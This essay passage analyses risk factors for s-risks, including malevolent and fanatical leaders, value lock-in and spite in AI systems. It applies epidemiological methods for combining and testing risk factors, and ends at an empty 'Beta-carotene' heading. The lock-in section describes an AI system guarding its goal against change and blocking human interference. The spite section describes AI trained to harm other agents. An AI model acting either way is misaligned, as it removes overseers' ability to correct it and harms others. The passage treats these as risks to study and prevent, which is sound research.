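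The reference entry *Risks from malevolent actors* concludes that malevolence is probably best regarded as a risk factor rather than a separate kind of risk, because its bad influence is so broad. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* rates work on the problem as "sometimes recommended" because the organisation knows of fewer good opportunities in this area than in its top priorities.

### Ideological fanaticism

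People without malevolent personalities can also do terrible things if they believe morality demands it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and his co-authors, describes fanatics as absolutely certain of their beliefs, convinced that humanity is divided between a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and willing to use any means necessary. The paper treats fanaticism as a risk factor related to malevolence but distinct from it, and argues that fanaticism helped cause most of the worst atrocities since 1800.

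Fanaticism and malevolence often occur together in leaders, but many fanatics would die for their cause, whereas malevolent people are usually self-centred. A test that kept malevolent people out of power could therefore still let in a sincere fanatic.

Fanaticism can make wars harder to avoid. If both sides consider a holy site too sacred to compromise over, they cannot settle the dispute by dividing it. Fanatics' threats may also be easier to believe than their promises. If someone thinks you are evil and deserve to die, you will probably believe their threat to kill you but may not trust their offer of peace.

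Fanatics might also want to punish people for ever, and advanced technology could make this possible. To find out how common such wishes are, the essay's authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They counted people who gave all of these answers:

- If hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering for ever.
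- The most evil people should experience unbearable pain for ever.
- At least 1% of all people deserve unbearable pain for ever.

In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of the people analysed gave all three answers, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. People who wanted to create hell tended to score higher on sadism and several measures of fanaticism, although the correlations were modest.

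The survey suggests that the wish for endless punishment is not limited to a few sadists, but its figures are not reliable estimates of how many people would actually create a hell. The questions were abstract, many people answered inconsistently, and the online samples did not represent whole populations.

In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a sociologist objected that ideologies can be dangerous precisely because they seem normal and rational, citing Indonesia, where anti-communist purges killed between 500,000 and a million people in 1965–66 with encouragement from Western powers that presented themselves as defenders of freedom. A co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism largely drove the killings, and that the liberal democracies involved had violated their own principles. Another commenter found this too convenient, since Marxists also say that communist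 atrocities violated communist principles.

The objection has some merit. If we call people fanatics because they took part in atrocities, fanaticism will seem to cause atrocities. The authors partly answer this by pointing out that some leaders showed signs of fanaticism long before they took power. Hitler, for example, expressed his certainty about race and his enthusiasm for violence in *Mein Kampf*, almost a decade before he ruled Germany. The sociologist's point is stronger for incidental s-risks, which people could cause without hating anyone.

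### Value lock-in

Value lock-in happens when a particular set of values gains control of the future and nobody can change those values. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide lists it as a risk factor, along with space settlement and the use of vast computing power by agents willing to cause suffering.

AI could cause lock-in because an AI system will usually have a reason to protect its goal. It would judge any change to that goal by the goal it has now, and by that standard the change would usually look bad. A system that defeated its competitors and could prevent humans from interfering might therefore pursue the same goal indefinitely. Human rulers could also lock in their values if technology let them live for ever. Space settlement could have a similar effect, because civilisations very far apart would struggle to agree on common rules later.

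Lock-in increases severity mainly by prolonging suffering. Suppose a regime causes one unit of suffering a year and has a 5% chance of ending each year. On average, it will last 20 years and cause 20 units. If lock-in reduces the yearly chance of its ending to 0.01%, it will last 10,000 years on average and cause 10,000 units, with no increase in suffering per year. This can apply to any type of s-risk, including natural suffering that people could relieve but have permanently decided to ignore.

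Althaus and his co-authors point out that fanatics could cause astronomical suffering even if they permanently controlled only 1% of the accessible universe. Whether anyone could remove them would depend on whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

### Spite in AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. It may be spiteful towards everyone, a particular group, or those it thinks have wronged it. An agent that punishes others only to deter them is not spiteful by this definition.

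A spiteful AI system might cause suffering because it values the harm directly, and it might also be more willing to fight. To see why, suppose two agents must divide 100 units of resources. If they fight, they destroy 20 units and each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so each can expect 40 units on average. If neither is spiteful, both will prefer any peaceful division that gives each between 40 and 60 units.

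Now suppose each agent subtracts α times the other's share from the value of its own. An agent that receives x units in a peaceful division will prefer peace to fighting if

x − α(100 − x) > 40 − 40α

which means that

x > (40 + 60α) / (1 + α)

If α is 0.5, each agent needs at least about 46.7 units, so the range of acceptable divisions shrinks from 40–60 to about 46.7–53.3. If α is 1, each needs 50, and only an exactly equal division will do. If α is 2, each needs about 53.3. That adds up to more than 100, so no peaceful division can satisfy them both, even though fighting still destroys a fifth of the resources. (The numbers are invented.)

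A system could become spiteful during training without anyone intending it. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest in a group, an agent can succeed by lowering the others' scores, so training may reward harming them. A reputation for spite can also make other agents give in. A system trained to imitate people might copy their vengefulness. It might also learn to punish, then punish too harshly. For example, agents might cooperate because each would punish any cheating forever. Then no agent cheats or carries out the punishment during training, so training never corrects its harshness.

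These causes suggest some fairly simple remedies, such as scoring agents on their own performance and filtering vengeful behaviour out of the training data. The Center on Long-Term Risk hopes such measures could reduce the danger even if developers otherwise fail to give a system the goals they intended. But it is not confident they would work, because nobody knows how reliably early training shapes the goals a system ends up with.

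### Do these count as risk factors?

A causal risk factor is useful only if people can identify it without knowing whether the bad outcome happened. Some of the proposed factors need rewording to pass this test.

Advanced technology meets the formal definition easily, since it is close to being a necessary condition for most s-risks. But it does not help us tell a dangerous advanced future from a safe one. Let T mean that humanity develops the technology an s-risk would need. If we leave natural s-risks aside, expected severity is close to zero without T, so

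E(S) ≈ P(T) × E(S | T)

Suppose P(T) is 80% and E(S | T) is 5 units, which makes the total 4 units. Lowering the probability of T by one percentage point would remove 0.05 units. Making the advanced future 10% less bad would remove 0.4 units, without requiring anyone to hold back technology with large benefits.

Conditions that vary between advanced futures would therefore be better risk factors than "advanced technology". Examples include how many groups can create huge numbers of minds without anyone else's consent, how much more it costs to build minds that do not suffer, and whether people settle space before they have rules they can enforce there.

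"Lack of adequate prevention" has a different problem. If "adequate" means good enough to prevent s-risks, then s-risks are more likely without it by definition, and no evidence could count against the claim. The 2019 wording, "lack of efforts", is better because efforts can be made and still fail.

To make the factor a testable hypothesis, we could measure effort directly, for example by counting the people who work on preventing s-risks or the money they spend. For competitive pressure, we could ask whether rival developers can check that the others are keeping a safety agreement. For indifference, we could measure the breadth of moral concern, for example by the share of people who would accept higher prices to spare animals or artificial minds from suffering. These are worth testing because any of them might turn out not to reduce s-risks. Measuring them separately also helps, because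 telling people about s-risks would address unawareness but would not stop a race between developers who already know.

"Inadequate security" also needs a measure that doesn't refer to s-risks. One possibility is the share of the world's computing power that someone other than its owner can inspect and shut down. Unlike military strength, this would reflect how well any minds running on the computers are protected. Conflict and hostility are easier to measure without referring to s-risks, since researchers can ask people how they regard their opponents and whether they would accept a compromise.

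Whether value lock-in is a risk factor depends on which values are locked in. Locking in a strong commitment to prevent suffering might lower expected severity. A more precise risk factor would be lock-in while the people or systems in control are willing to allow vast suffering. In a comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one of its authors similarly argues that what matters most about an imbalance of power is the values of whoever holds it.

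Malevolence and fanaticism are candidate risk factors as long as researchers assess them before the harm occurs. For malevolence, this means rating leaders before they take power, ideally with tests that a clever liar cannot manipulate, though no such tests exist yet. Spite in AI systems should be easier to test for, because researchers can run the same system many times under different conditions. They could let a system give up some of its own payoff to hurt another agent in a final round, when neither the victim nor anyone else will learn who did it. A system that hurts others only to deter them would have no reason to do so in that round.

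## How risk factors combine

Baumann thinks that most of the expected suffering from s-risks lies in futures where several risk factors coincide. He also thinks that the danger is superlinear, meaning that it grows faster than the number of factors. In his 2019 post, which the Center on Long-Term Risk also published, he guessed that a world with all four of his factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one.

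His reason is that good conditions elsewhere can partly compensate for a bad one. Without advanced technology, the amount of suffering stays limited even if people are hostile, badly policed and indifferent. A society that enforces a few basic rules, such as a ban on deliberately harming others, can plausibly avoid the worst outcomes even if its values are polarised and it makes little effort at prevention. If many thoughtful and influential people work on prevention, they will probably find a way to avert the worst even when other conditions are bad. A political system that strikes fair compromises may still give enough weight to the few people who care about suffering, even where technology is powerful. Technology can help here by making it easier to be kind, as better stunning methods do in slaughterhouses.

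The argument is most convincing for technology, which is close to a necessary condition for most s-risks. It is weaker for fair political compromise, which mainly protects those who take part in it. Animals do not take part, and factory farming is widespread in peaceful democracies with working courts, where many people care at least somewhat about animals. So when suffering is a by-product, technology and indifference may be enough to cause it without hostility or malevolence.

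### Adding, multiplying and substituting

Take two factors, A and B. Let r₀ be the risk when neither is present, rA and rB the risk when only one is, and rAB the risk when both are. There are three simple ways in which the factors might combine:

- In an additive combination, each factor adds the same amount of risk whether or not the other is present, so rAB = rA + rB − r₀.
- In a multiplicative combination, each factor multiplies the risk by the same number whether or not the other is present, so rAB = rA × rB / r₀.
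- Substitutes can each do the damage alone, so the second adds nothing and rAB is simply the larger of rA and rB.

A burglar who finds the front door unlocked gains nothing from an open window, so the two risk factors are substitutes. In *On the evolution of concepts*, Pearce and Greenland (2022) discuss a similar pattern called "competitive action" and note that, on at least one interpretation, it is a form of antagonism, in which one factor blocks the effect the other would have had alone.

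Real risk factors may not fit any of these patterns exactly. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses data on lung cancer from a study of smoking and asbestos. The risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The risk with both lies between the roughly 1.5% expected if the effects were additive and the roughly 5.8% expected if they were multiplicative. Epidemiologists call such a combination super-additive, because the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects.

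Smoking and asbestos together are 4.7 times as bad as smoking alone, so the pair easily passes Baumann's test. The test is stricter than super-additivity because it compares total risks rather than increases over the baseline. Suppose the baseline risk is 1% and each of two factors multiplies it by 1.5. One factor raises the risk to 1.5%, and both raise it to 2.25%. The combination is super-additive, because each factor alone adds 0.5 percentage points and the two together add 1.25. But it fails Baumann's test, because the risk with both factors is only 1.5 times the risk with one. Multiplicative factors of equal strength pass only if each more than doubles the risk.

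Some risk factors for s-risks seem likely to multiply each other's effects. Technology mainly raises the severity of a bad outcome, hostility can raise its probability, and expected severity is the product of the two.

### Causes with missing parts

In 1976, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model that explains why factors might depend on one another. Rothman and Greenland (2005) introduce it in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* with the example of a light switch. Flipping the switch turns on the light only if the wiring is intact, the power is on and the bulb works. The switch, wiring, power and bulb are component causes. Together they form a sufficient cause, in which every component is needed.

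An outcome can have several sufficient causes, and one component can belong to more than one of them. The components of a sufficient cause need not act at the same time. Rothman and Greenland describe someone whose head injury permanently damages their balance. Years later, the person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The earlier injury and the ice interacted to cause the fracture.

On this model, a factor's strength depends on how common its partner factors are. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with yellow shanks, a trait that some strains of fowl develop if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds yellow corn to some birds and white corn to others, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. The mechanism is the same on both farms,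 but each farmer notices only the component that varies on their own farm.

*How Do Risk Factors Work Together?* (Kraemer and colleagues, 2001) gives a numerical example. Suppose 20% of people carry a certain gene and 10% live in a toxic environment, independently of whether they have the gene. Carriers in the toxic environment have a 99% risk of a disorder, and everyone else has a 5% risk. A researcher who knows only about the gene will find a 14.4% risk among carriers, because most of them live in safe environments. If everyone lived in the toxic environment, the carriers' risk would be 99%, with no change in the gene.

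Sadistic rulers of the past did not have the technology to cause suffering on an astronomical scale. If malevolence and advanced technology are components of the same sufficient cause, estimates based on the historical record will be too low for how dangerous malevolence becomes once that technology is widespread.

In Rothman's model, a good condition compensates completely for a bad one if it removes a component that the outcome requires. If every s-risk required all four factors, a world with only three would be no more dangerous than a world with none. Baumann claims only that good conditions partly compensate for bad ones, which is more plausible because different s-risks probably require different combinations of factors.

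### Four factors worked through

Suppose there are four independent factors, each with a 30% chance of being present. With none of them, the probability of an s-risk is 0.1%. All s-risks are equally severe, so we can ignore severity. In the multiplicative version of the example, each factor present multiplies the risk by four. In the additive version, each adds 0.3 percentage points. The two versions therefore agree about worlds with no factors or one, and differ only about combinations. (The numbers are invented.)

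| Factors present | Chance of such a world | Risk if factors multiply | Share of total risk | Risk if factors add | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| 1 | 41.2% | 0.4% | 12.6% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| 2 | 26.5% | 1.6% | 32.5% | 0.7% | 40.3% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 6.4% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 16.4% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 25.6% | 15.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% |

The total risk is the average of the risks in each kind of world, weighted by how likely each kind is. If the factors multiply, the total is about 1.30%, and about 86% of it comes from the 35% of worlds with two or more factors. In that case, a world with two factors has four times the risk of a world with one, so both of Baumann's claims hold.

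If the factors add, the total risk is 0.46%. Having two factors is only 1.75 times as bad as having one, so Baumann's condition fails. Worlds with two or more factors still account for 59% of the risk, because such worlds are fairly common and each factor makes them somewhat worse.

If each factor instead had only a 10% chance of being present but still multiplied the risk by four, worlds with two or more factors would account for only about 36% of the total risk. Risk would still grow superlinearly with the number of factors, but combinations would be too rare to make up most of it. Baumann's claim about where the risk lies therefore requires separate evidence of how common the factors are.

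Even in the multiplicative case in the table, the world with all four factors accounts for only about 16% of the risk, because it is the least likely world as well as by far the most dangerous. Worlds with two or three factors account for about 70%, and someone who prepared only for the world with all four would neglect them.

### Why the shares exceed 100%

The population attributable fraction of a factor is Ord's measure of its contribution divided by the total risk, so it gives the share of the risk that would disappear without the factor. If p is the chance that the factor is present and RR is the number by which it multiplies the risk, then

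attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

In the multiplicative example, p is 0.3 and RR is 4 for each of the four factors, so each factor's fraction is 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. The four fractions add up to about 189%.

The shares of cases attributed to different risk factors can add up to more than 100%, because a case that needs two factors counts towards both. For example, if a catastrophe needs both a war and a secret weapons programme, removing either would prevent it. Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, per 100,000 people per year. The rate is 1 among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. Without smoking, the last group would have 3 cases, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12, or 75%. Without drinking, the group would have 4, so drinking accounts for 8,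 or 67%.

The simplest way to explain these numbers is to divide the 12 cases into four groups. One would have happened without either smoking or drinking, 2 needed only drinking, 3 needed only smoking, and 6 needed both. Those 6 count towards both smoking and drinking, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

The shares of cases due to different causes can add up to more than 100%, because a case can have more than one cause. People sometimes overlook this. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health suggested that work exposures caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics replied that after subtracting the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, much less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland point out that this reply assumes every case has only one cause. It would be the same mistake to argue that technology cannot account for 80% of s-risks because malevolence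 already accounts for half.

We can find how much risk remains after removing several factors by multiplying the shares that remain after removing each one. *Economic Burden of Not Complying with Canadian Food Recommendations in 2018* uses this method to avoid counting the same illness twice. In the example, removing one factor leaves 1/1.9 of the risk, so removing all four leaves (1/1.9)⁴, or about 8%. The method assumes that the factors are independent and that their effects multiply.

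The formula for a single factor can also go wrong when factors are not independent. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* considers two exposures that nobody has together. One affects 20% of people and doubles their risk, and the other affects 30% and triples it. The formula gives fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%, or 54% in total, but removing both exposures would prevent only about 44% of cases. The total is too high because the formula treats everyone without one exposure as having the baseline risk, when some of them have the other exposure. No case is counted twice. Directly counting the cases due to each exposure gives 11% and 33%, which add up to 44%.

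### How much one change achieves

Removing a factor completely is usually unrealistic, but halving its probability from 30% to 15% would reduce the total risk by about 24% in the multiplicative example and about 10% in the additive one. The reduction is larger when factors multiply because it also prevents some of the damage that the other three would have done in combination with this one.

Working on a single factor can be enough to reduce a superlinear risk. Rothman and Greenland point out that blocking any one component of a sufficient cause prevents the cases that would have resulted from that cause, so there is no need to identify the other components. If a scenario requires a sadistic ruler, vast computing power and the absence of any outside check, reliably preventing any one of the three is enough to stop it, so we can choose whichever is easiest to prevent.

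Further changes achieve less. In the multiplicative example, halving the probability of a second factor brings the total reduction to about 42%, less than twice the 24% from the first change, because the first change has already prevented some of the combinations.

Two risk factors are substitutes if either is enough to cause an s-risk. Removing one does not prevent the s-risk when the other is present, so before relying on removing one factor, a planner should check whether the s-risk could occur without it. Removing malevolent leaders, for instance, would leave the s-risks that ordinary indifference can cause.

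Interaction also affects where a change does the most good. In VanderWeele and Knol's lung cancer data, removing asbestos would prevent about 36 cases per 1,000 smokers and only about 6 per 1,000 non-smokers, even though asbestos multiplies the risk by less than five among smokers and by about six among non-smokers. Deciding whom to protect first therefore requires comparing differences in risk, because comparing ratios can favor the group where fewer cases would be prevented. By the same reasoning, a safeguard against malevolent leaders may do the most good where powerful technology and weak institutions are already present, even if it reduces the risk by a smaller proportion there.

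### Factors that occur together

The worked example assumes the factors are independent, but real factors probably are not. For example, political instability may bring malevolent people to power, and hostility may make rivals less willing to slow down for safety.

Suppose the world is equally likely to turn out stable or unstable. Each of the four factors has a 10% chance of being present in a stable world and a 50% chance in an unstable one. The overall chance of each factor is still 30%, but the factors now tend to occur together. If their effects multiply, the total risk rises from 1.30% to about 2.10%. If they add, it stays at 0.46%. Correlation raises the total risk only if the factors reinforce each other, and lowers it if they are substitutes.

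We also need to know why factors occur together. Kraemer and colleagues distinguish five relations between two risk factors by asking which comes first, whether they are correlated, and whether one alone predicts the outcome best.

| Relation | Order in time | Correlated? | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is a proxy for A | A first, or neither | Yes | A alone |
| A and B overlap | Neither first | Yes | Both |
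| A and B are independent | Neither first | No | Both |
| B is a mediator of A | A first | Yes | B alone, or both |
| A is a moderator of B | A first | No | Both |

A proxy predicts an outcome only because of its connection with another factor. Yellow fingers, for example, predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If poor access to health care and education contributed to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, low social status could predict the disorder merely because poorer families have less access. Military spending might likewise predict s-risks only because hostile states spend more on weapons. Listing both spending and hostility as risk factors would then overstate the danger.

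A mediator is a step through which an earlier factor has its effect. For example, sharing needles can lead to AIDS through HIV infection. Suppose half of all possible futures are politically unstable, and a malevolent leader takes power in 40% of the unstable ones and 10% of the others. If the probability of an s-risk is 2% under such a leader and zero otherwise, the total risk is 0.5%.

Guaranteeing stability would cut the risk to 0.2%. Keeping malevolent leaders out of power would cut it to zero, so guaranteeing stability as well would not reduce it further. Unstable futures are four times as dangerous as stable ones, but only because they produce malevolent leaders more often. A planner who multiplied the risk by four for instability and then raised it again for malevolence would count the same danger twice.

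Someone could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that instability is harmless, because comparing stable and unstable futures with the same kind of leader would show no difference. In *Looking Back on “Causal Thinking in the Health Sciences”*, Kaufman and Poole (2000) criticise a similar method in studies of social class and mortality. Researchers often hold other influences on mortality constant to isolate the effect of class, but class affects many of those influences, so they may remove part of the effect they want to measure.

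A moderator changes how strongly another factor affects the outcome without changing how common that factor is. Kraemer and colleagues cite evidence that early puberty matters more for panic disorder in girls than in boys, which would make sex a moderator. Advanced technology could moderate malevolence by increasing the harm that a malevolent ruler can do. But if surveillance technology also helped malevolent people gain power, technology and malevolent rule would be correlated. Malevolent rule would then be a mediator, because technology would cause some of its harm by making such rule more likely.

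Kraemer and colleagues therefore criticise prevention programmes that attack many factors at once in a "blunderbuss fashion". Some of the targets will be proxies or markers, and work on them takes effort away from the causes. They also warn that changing only one link in a causal chain may have little effect, and suggest working on each link in turn. This is consistent with Rothman's point about blocking one component, because a programme that only weakens a link, or leaves other routes open, will prevent fewer cases than one that blocks something essential.

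### Evidence that could tell the models apart

There is no record of s-risks, so any evidence about how their risk factors combine has to be indirect. *Fitting additive Poisson models* (Boshuizen and Feskens, 2010) notes that most epidemiologists use models that assume from the start that the effects of risk factors multiply. VanderWeele and Knol suspect that they do so largely for convenience, so this practice does not settle the question. Even a model that fits the data well would not reveal the mechanism. Kraemer and colleagues describe a hypothetical population in which an additive model and two other common models all fit the data perfectly, but only the additive one shows no interaction.

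Smaller disasters could provide some evidence. Researchers could sort past societies by which factors were present and compare how often mass atrocities followed. They would need societies with only one factor as well as societies with several, to separate the effect of a combination from the effects of its parts. They would also need a lot of data. With the numbers in the worked example, 1,000 observations of societies with two factors would produce about 7 disasters if the factors add and 16 if they multiply. With 100 observations, the expected numbers would be 0.7 and 1.6, and about a fifth of samples that size would contain no disasters even if the factors multiplied. Atrocities may be more common than this, but factors may not combine in the same way at the scale of s-risks.

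Case studies could test the compensation argument more directly. The most informative cases would be societies where several risk factors were present but one important condition was good, such as hostile, polarised societies with independent courts. If the courts repeatedly stopped persecution, that would support Baumann's view that enforcing basic rules can compensate for other failings. It would count against his view if persecution went ahead anyway or the courts joined in. Researchers would have to choose the cases before looking at the outcomes, because a search for disasters that good institutions averted will find only successes.

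Forecasters could also estimate the risk for particular combinations of factors. Four factors that are each present or absent give 16 combinations, and estimates for all of them would show whether the forecasters expect the factors to add, multiply or substitute for one another. Asking only how much each factor matters would not show this. The estimates would still be opinions, but critics could challenge a specific claim, such as that hostility adds little risk once a malevolent ruler has permanent control.

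## How medicine separates causes from correlates

A doctor who calls a risk factor reliable may mean that it predicts disease accurately, or that changing it would change how many people fall ill. Good predictors can stop working when circumstances change. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of influenza from internet searches for symptoms, but it became inaccurate, and Schooling and Jones suggest that the relation between searches and illness may have shifted. Causes usually carry over better to new circumstances, but not always. Discouraging smoking, for example, won't reduce lung cancer in a population where nobody smokes.

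An s-risk would arise in circumstances unlike any on record, so a condition that accompanied past disasters without causing them would predict it poorly. Medical researchers have decades of practice distinguishing such conditions from causes.

### How an association can mislead

Confounding happens when something else influences both the suspected cause and the outcome. Women who took hormone replacement therapy had less heart disease than other women, which made the treatment look protective. But Schooling and Jones point out that the women who took hormones also had fewer accidents, which hormones should not prevent. They probably differed from the other women in some way that kept them healthier and safer.

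Researchers can test for confounding by checking an outcome that the suspected cause cannot affect. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, imagine a study of whether alcohol causes tuberculosis. Overcrowded housing might lead people to drink and also spread the disease, so the researchers adjust for it. They then check whether drinkers have more head lice, which overcrowding spreads but alcohol doesn't cause. If drinkers still have more lice after the adjustment, the researchers have probably measured overcrowding badly, and their tuberculosis result is suspect too.

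Reverse causation means that the outcome produces the supposed cause. Tuberculosis can marginalize people, who may then start to drink. If researchers ask patients about alcohol after their diagnosis, drinking could look like the cause of their illness.

Selection bias comes from how people end up in a study. Suppose researchers want to know whether domestic crises cause perforated ulcers, and compare ulcer patients in hospital with patients having hernia operations. Someone whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can postpone a hernia operation. The ulcer patients will therefore report more recent crises even if crises have no effect on ulcers.

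### Hill's nine viewpoints

The ulcer example comes from *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture by Austin Bradford Hill (1965), the statistician who, with Richard Doll, had linked smoking to lung cancer. Hill asked when doctors may conclude that an association is causal. For preventive medicine, he said, the decisive question is whether changing the suspected cause will change how often the illness occurs, which is also the question that defines a causal risk factor. He proposed looking at the evidence from nine viewpoints.

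| Viewpoint | Question | Hill's example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the outcome among exposed people? | Chimney sweeps once died of scrotal cancer at about 200 times the rate of other workers |
| Consistency | Do different researchers find it in different places and by different methods? | 36 studies linked smoking to lung cancer |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one particular outcome? | Nickel refiners had high rates of lung and nasal cancer but not of other causes of death |
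| Temporality | Which came first? | A diet may lead to a disease, or early disease may change the diet |
| Gradient | Does more exposure go with more disease? | Lung cancer deaths rise with the number of cigarettes smoked |
| Plausibility | Does a known mechanism explain it? | A nineteenth-century essayist thought it absurd to blame typhus on vermin |
| Coherence | Does it fit what else we know about the disease? | Lung cancer became more common as smoking did |
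| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the outcome? | People give up smoking |
| Analogy | Does something similar have a similar effect? | After thalidomide, slighter evidence would count against another drug in pregnancy |

Hill did not intend these as a checklist, and said that none was indispensable. Most epidemiologists now treat order in time as essential, because a cause has to come before its effect. But this order can be hard to establish. A slow disease can change someone's habits years before a doctor diagnoses it, so an early symptom may look like a cause.

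An important part of the case against smoking was that lung cancer deaths rose with the number of cigarettes smoked. Among British doctors, annual deaths from lung cancer per 1,000 were 0.07 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked 1–14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15–24 and 2.27 for 25 or more. But Shimonovich and colleagues argue that such a gradient is weaker evidence than people tend to think, because confounding can easily produce one. If people in more crowded housing drink more, tuberculosis will rise steadily with alcohol even if alcohol has no effect on it. A real cause may also show no gradient if it acts only above some threshold, as allergens can.

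The gradient for smoking is convincing mainly because it is so steep. The heaviest smokers died of lung cancer at 32 times the rate of non-smokers. Hill argued that any confounder that could explain such a large difference would be so closely tied to smoking that somebody should have noticed it. But smokers died of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers, and he thought it much easier to imagine that diet or lack of exercise explained this smaller difference.

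The weight of consistent results depends more on the variety of the studies than on their number. Of the 36 studies of smoking, 29 looked back at the habits of people already ill and 7 followed people forward in time. These methods have different weaknesses, so one error is unlikely to explain all the results. Repeating the ulcer study in fifty hospitals, however, would give the same wrong answer each time. For this reason, reviewers using GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, do not raise a rating merely because results agree, though they lower it when results differ without explanation.

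### Random allocation, by researchers and by inheritance

In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatment by chance. If they could assign alcohol this way, overcrowding and everything else that affects tuberculosis, including factors nobody has measured, would be about equally common among drinkers and abstainers. Any later difference in disease would be due to the alcohol or to luck, and a large enough trial makes luck an unlikely explanation. GRADE therefore starts evidence from randomised trials at "high" certainty and evidence from other studies at "low".

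Trials are often impossible or unethical, and few last long enough to show the effects of decades of exposure. Mendelian randomisation uses inherited genetic variants instead. Each child receives a random half of each parent's genes. If one version of a gene raises the level of a substance in the blood, researchers can compare people who inherited that version with people who did not, much as they would in a lifelong trial of higher levels. People's habits do not affect which version they inherit, and disease cannot change it later, so the method avoids most confounding and reverse causation.

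The simplest calculation divides one effect by another:

effect of the factor = effect of the variant on the outcome / effect of the variant on the factor

Suppose a genetic variant raises cholesterol by 0.2 units and the log odds of heart disease by 0.1. (The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not.) The estimated effect of cholesterol is then 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 log odds per unit, so each additional unit multiplies the odds of heart disease by about 1.65.

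This works only if the variant affects the disease solely through the factor in question. *Addressing dyslipidemic risk beyond LDL-cholesterol* explains that this assumption often fails for blood fats because one gene may influence several of them at once.

Mendelian randomisation can also reveal causes that ordinary comparisons miss. Schooling and Jones give the example of telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. Telomere length does not seem to predict kidney cancer in observational studies, yet people whose genes give them longer telomeres are at greater risk. This appears to contradict the claim in Gerstein (2002), *Epidemiologic analyses of risk factors, risk indicators, risk markers, and causal factors*, that every causal factor is a risk factor, although Gerstein also wrote that risk factors are usually not causal.

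### LDL cholesterol

Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) carries cholesterol in the blood, and people with more LDL cholesterol have more heart attacks. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) used genetic variants to test whether LDL cholesterol causes heart attacks. In observational studies, an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much people's levels vary, was associated with 1.54 times the odds of a heart attack. When the increase came from inherited variants, the odds were 2.13 times as high. The genetic effect may be larger because it lasts from birth. *Lifelong Reduction of LDL-Cholesterol Related to a Common Variant* (Linsel-Nitschke, Götz and colleagues, 2008) had already found less coronary disease among people with a variant that lowers LDL throughout life.

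Drug trials support the same conclusion. *Low-density lipoproteins cause atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease* (Ference, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2017), a consensus statement for the European Atherosclerosis Society, combined more than 200 genetic studies, observational studies and randomised trials. According to *Landscape of Statin as a Cornerstone in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, the risk of cardiovascular disease rose steadily with exposure to LDL cholesterol, and lowering LDL reduced it in proportion.

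LDL therefore passes every main test. It comes before the disease, higher levels do more harm, several kinds of study agree, and people who lower it have fewer heart attacks. Ference and colleagues expect this benefit only if the treatment does no other harm that cancels it out.

### HDL cholesterol

Raising high-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol looked like an equally promising way to prevent heart disease. In observational studies, each standard deviation increase in HDL cholesterol was associated with 38% lower odds of a heart attack. The mechanism was also plausible, since HDL helps carry cholesterol away from the tissues.

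Voight and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first looked at a variant of the gene *LIPG* that raises HDL, in 20,913 people who had had heart attacks and 95,407 who had not. If HDL were as protective as it appeared, carriers should have had about 13% lower odds of a heart attack. Their odds were only 1% lower, a difference well within the range of chance. *High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox* reports that the team then combined 14 common variants into a score and compared 12,482 heart attack patients with 41,331 other people. An increase in HDL of one standard deviation due to these variants was associated with 7% lower odds of a heart attack. The 95% confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 26% higher, which excluded the 38% reduction seen in the observational studies but not a smaller benefit.

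*CANHEART*, an article about whether HDL is specifically a risk factor for heart disease, describes several large randomised trials in which drugs that raised HDL also failed to improve patients' health. A later drug, anacetrapib, did reduce coronary events in a trial published in 2017, but it also lowered LDL, which could explain the benefit.

The genetic evidence has since become less clear. *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease* revisits the *LIPG* variant with data on 122,733 people with coronary disease, about six times as many cases as before. Carriers had 10% lower odds of the disease, close to the original prediction. The first study had been too small to rule out an effect of that size. But other genes do not fit the idea that HDL is protective. *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* describes a rare variant of *SCARB1* that raises both HDL and the risk of heart disease,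 and variants of *ABCA1* that lower HDL without raising the risk.

A reasonable reading is that the amount of cholesterol in HDL does not itself protect people, although some of the processes that raise it may. If so, "raise HDL" describes several different interventions, which may affect the heart differently even if they affect HDL identically. The same could be true of "reduce polarisation". A government might do it by brokering compromises or by imprisoning the opposition, and opinion surveys might show similar results for a while.

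### Beta-carotene

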